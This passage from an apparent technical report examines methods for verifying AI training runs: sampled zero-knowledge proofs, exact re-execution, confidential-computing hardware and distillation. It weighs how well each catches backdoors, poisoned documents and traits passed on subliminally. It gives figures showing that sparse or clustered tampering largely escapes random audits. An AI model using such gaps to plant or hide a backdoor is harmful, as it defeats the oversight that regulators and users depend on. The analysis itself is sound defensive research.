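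*zkDL* (2023) reports a faster time than Kaizen, less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights, so proving time evidently depends on the network and the proof system as well as the number of weights. But a modern pretraining run is far larger than either example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would add an overhead about 500,000 times as large as the training itself.

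Their own proposal tries to avoid this by proving only random pieces of the run:

1. Before training, the company commits to its data, starting weights, architecture and settings.
2. At every step, its GPUs hash several intermediate results in each layer and publish the hashes. Devices on the network independently hash the messages that pass between machines.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its intermediate results.
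4. The company re-runs that step and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the hashes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Most of the extra cost comes from forcing the GPUs to produce identical results every time. They base that part of the estimate on a 7-billion-weight model running on eight GPUs, and the full-scale figures are targets, not measurements. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has done this, and they would count a proof for a model with a million weights as a success. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which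 matter for current frontier models.

Even if everything worked as planned, the sampling would be better at catching frauds that change many entries than frauds that change only a few. The auditor checks 4,605 entries of each chosen result, so the probability of missing a deviation in 1% of the entries is only about 10⁻²⁰, but the auditor has less than a 0.5% chance of finding a deviation that affects one entry in a million.

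Choosing which steps to check is a bigger problem. Based on the paper's estimates, proving one step at this scale would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, while the whole training run takes around 10 million. Checking ten steps would take less than 1% of the run's compute. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and the company adds an undeclared document in 250 of them. Ten random checks have a 2.5% chance of including one of those steps. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 1,200 checks, which would take 8.6 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the training itself.

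The first use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind is checking whether a company has exceeded a legal limit on training computation. Such a violation would involve a large part of the run, so a few random checks would probably catch it, but a handful of poisoned documents is close to the worst case for their method.

### Re-running the training

If an auditor may see the data and weights, repeating the training takes much less computation than proving it. The difficulty is again floating-point arithmetic, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and the order affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, rounding after each step, and 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first.

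Some auditors therefore allow a margin of error. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stretches of training and measures how far the resulting weights are from the committed ones. The choice depends on something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain, so the trainer can't predict it. But a margin wide enough for honest rounding differences might hide a small deliberate change. Donaghy and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods of checking training, because a backdoor needs so few documents.

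They removed the margin by fixing the order of every sum and replacing each machine's own random number generator with a common one. Anyone can repeat a step of their run on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get a bit-for-bit identical result. They used this method to pretrain a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much data as a comparable open model. Their model scored 50.1 on a standard set of benchmarks, and the comparable model scored 61.5.

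The run took 48 GPUs about four weeks, so one GPU would need about 3.7 years to repeat it at the same efficiency. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. Suppose someone had added undeclared documents to 250 steps scattered at random. An auditor could re-run ten of the roughly 810 hundred-step stretches in about 370 GPU-hours and would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the altered steps. If all the tampering fell within a single stretch, the chance of catching it would be just over 1%. The regulator can rule out tampering of that kind only by making sure that the volunteers together cover the entire run.

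Larger models are harder to audit in practice. To re-run a stretch of training, the auditor needs the full training state from the start of that stretch. Xia and colleagues record this state as including the optimizer's memory, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. For a model with 405 billion weights, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes per checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that faulty chips would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 calculations in a run of that size. Each one would show up as a mismatch in an exact re-run, and so far nobody has a reliable way to tell such an error from tampering.

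Re-execution requires the regulator to trust whoever re-runs the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) acknowledges that its method, unlike zero-knowledge proofs, needs a trusted third-party auditor. When everything is public, as with OPEN-1B, the regulator can repeat any step itself and needs to trust only the software. That trust still matters, because the library that makes the results reproducible is proprietary. When the data and weights are secret, the company must also trust the auditor not to leak them.

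### Trusting the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that an outsider can trace this signature back to the manufacturer and so learn what is running. Recent GPUs have this feature too, and *PAL*M* (2026) notes that they make it possible to train models in a protected area. The company could then get a certificate for its training run while keeping its data and weights secret, without the enormous computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires.

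*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a prototype called AICert. It uses a security chip, found in most servers, to record the software, the training data and the resulting weights, and to issue a certificate that ties them together. But it covers only fine-tuning and doesn't address poisoned data, and nobody outside the project had audited it.

Older GPUs lack protected areas. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a workaround in which a small protected program on the main processor holds the random values, the optimizer and the model, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation. The protected program checks the GPU's calculations by repeating a random part of them. This setup also deals with tampered randomness, because the trainer never chooses the random values. Like other random checks, these can miss rare tampering.

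Anyone who relies on such a certificate has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that the company with physical control of the machine can't extract the signing key from it. Namazi and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few firms make the chips, which complicates an agreement between rival countries, and they expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Their own scheme also relies on hardware, since an auditor has to trust the devices that monitor the network. Those devices can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

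The signed fingerprint also only identifies the software. If the training code contains a malicious loss function, the hardware will still certify that the company ran that code.

### Distilling into fresh weights

The company could perhaps avoid proving the original pretraining by starting a new network from jointly generated random weights, training it on text written by the old model, and proving that training run instead. This is distillation, with the old model as teacher and the new one as student. The student inherits none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor that depends on a dormant branch, a special first layer or weights that resist gradient descent has no direct way to reach the student. If the student has a public architecture, an architectural backdoor doesn't carry over either.

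Some evidence suggests that hidden remnants of a suppressed ability do not carry over when a model is distilled into fresh weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) started with models trained to suppress an ability, such as Korean or arithmetic. These models quickly relearned it with further training, while students distilled from them into random weights still lacked the ability and took substantially longer to relearn it. By analogy, a backdoor that safety training had only suppressed might not reach the student at all.

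But a teacher can pass on traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. They then trained students on the filtered sequences and counted how many developed a stronger preference for that animal than every student in a control group.

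| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are in percentage points of probability for the animal's name. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), published a few months earlier, had described the effect as requiring the teacher and student to be the same model. The newer results show that different starting weights make the effect much weaker but don't always prevent it. The largest increase among students with different starting weights and data order was 61.1 points. The models had only 160 million weights and the trait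 was a simple preference, so these results provide little evidence about whether a triggered act of sabotage would carry over.

The regulator would therefore have to vouch for the teacher's text as it would for any other corpus, and reading it might not be enough. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In one family of models, 40–92% of the effect remained. The frequencies had carried the preference, so a filter would have found nothing wrong with any single sequence. The company should at least train the student only on text. Many developers instead use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which nobody can read through for signs of sabotage. Tang and colleagues found that these probabilities also pass on preferences more consistently and with less training.

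A dishonest company could also add poisoned documents to the teacher's outputs. The regulator could choose the prompts and require a proof that each output came from the committed teacher, but proving 10 billion tokens would take about 270,000 GPU-hours at about 50 seconds per 512 tokens, a typical speed in Liang and colleagues' estimates for small models. The proof also wouldn't rule out poisoned documents generated by a malicious teacher.

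Distillation doesn't make the training proof take much less computation either. A student that starts from random weights has to learn everything again, so its training may be nearly as long as the pretraining it replaces. The main advantage of distillation is that a company that has no records of the original run, or bought the base model from somebody else, can start again with known random values and a known data order.

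### The obligations and what can be proved

The last column concerns language models of the size that companies sell.

| What the company has to show | What this excludes | What it leaves | Can the company prove it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran the declared training on the committed corpus | Hand-made weights and undeclared documents | Anything harmful in the corpus, seed or procedure | Not in zero knowledge. Donaghy and colleagues made exact re-execution possible for a public model with 1.6 billion weights |
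| It did not choose the random values | Backdoors planted in the starting weights | Repeated attempts to get a convenient seed | Joint generation is easy. Proving that the run used the result requires the first row |
| It fixed the corpus before training | Later changes to the data | Poison already in the corpus | Yes, with a commitment made in advance |
| The corpus is clean | Poisoned data from any source | Accidental bad behaviour learned from ordinary text | No. A filter or source list excludes only some kinds of poison |
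| The data came in a random order | Backdoors planted through ordering | Poison in the documents themselves | The method exists, but the proof requires the first row |
| The architecture and loss are the declared ones | Hidden layers and tampered training code | A harmful design that reviewers miss | Reviewers can check a public design. Proving its use requires the first row |
| The deployed weights match the proved ones | A swapped model or an undeclared rounding method | Bad behaviour that appears only after declared rounding or compilation | For the weights, yes in principle. Proving that every answer came from them is still too slow |
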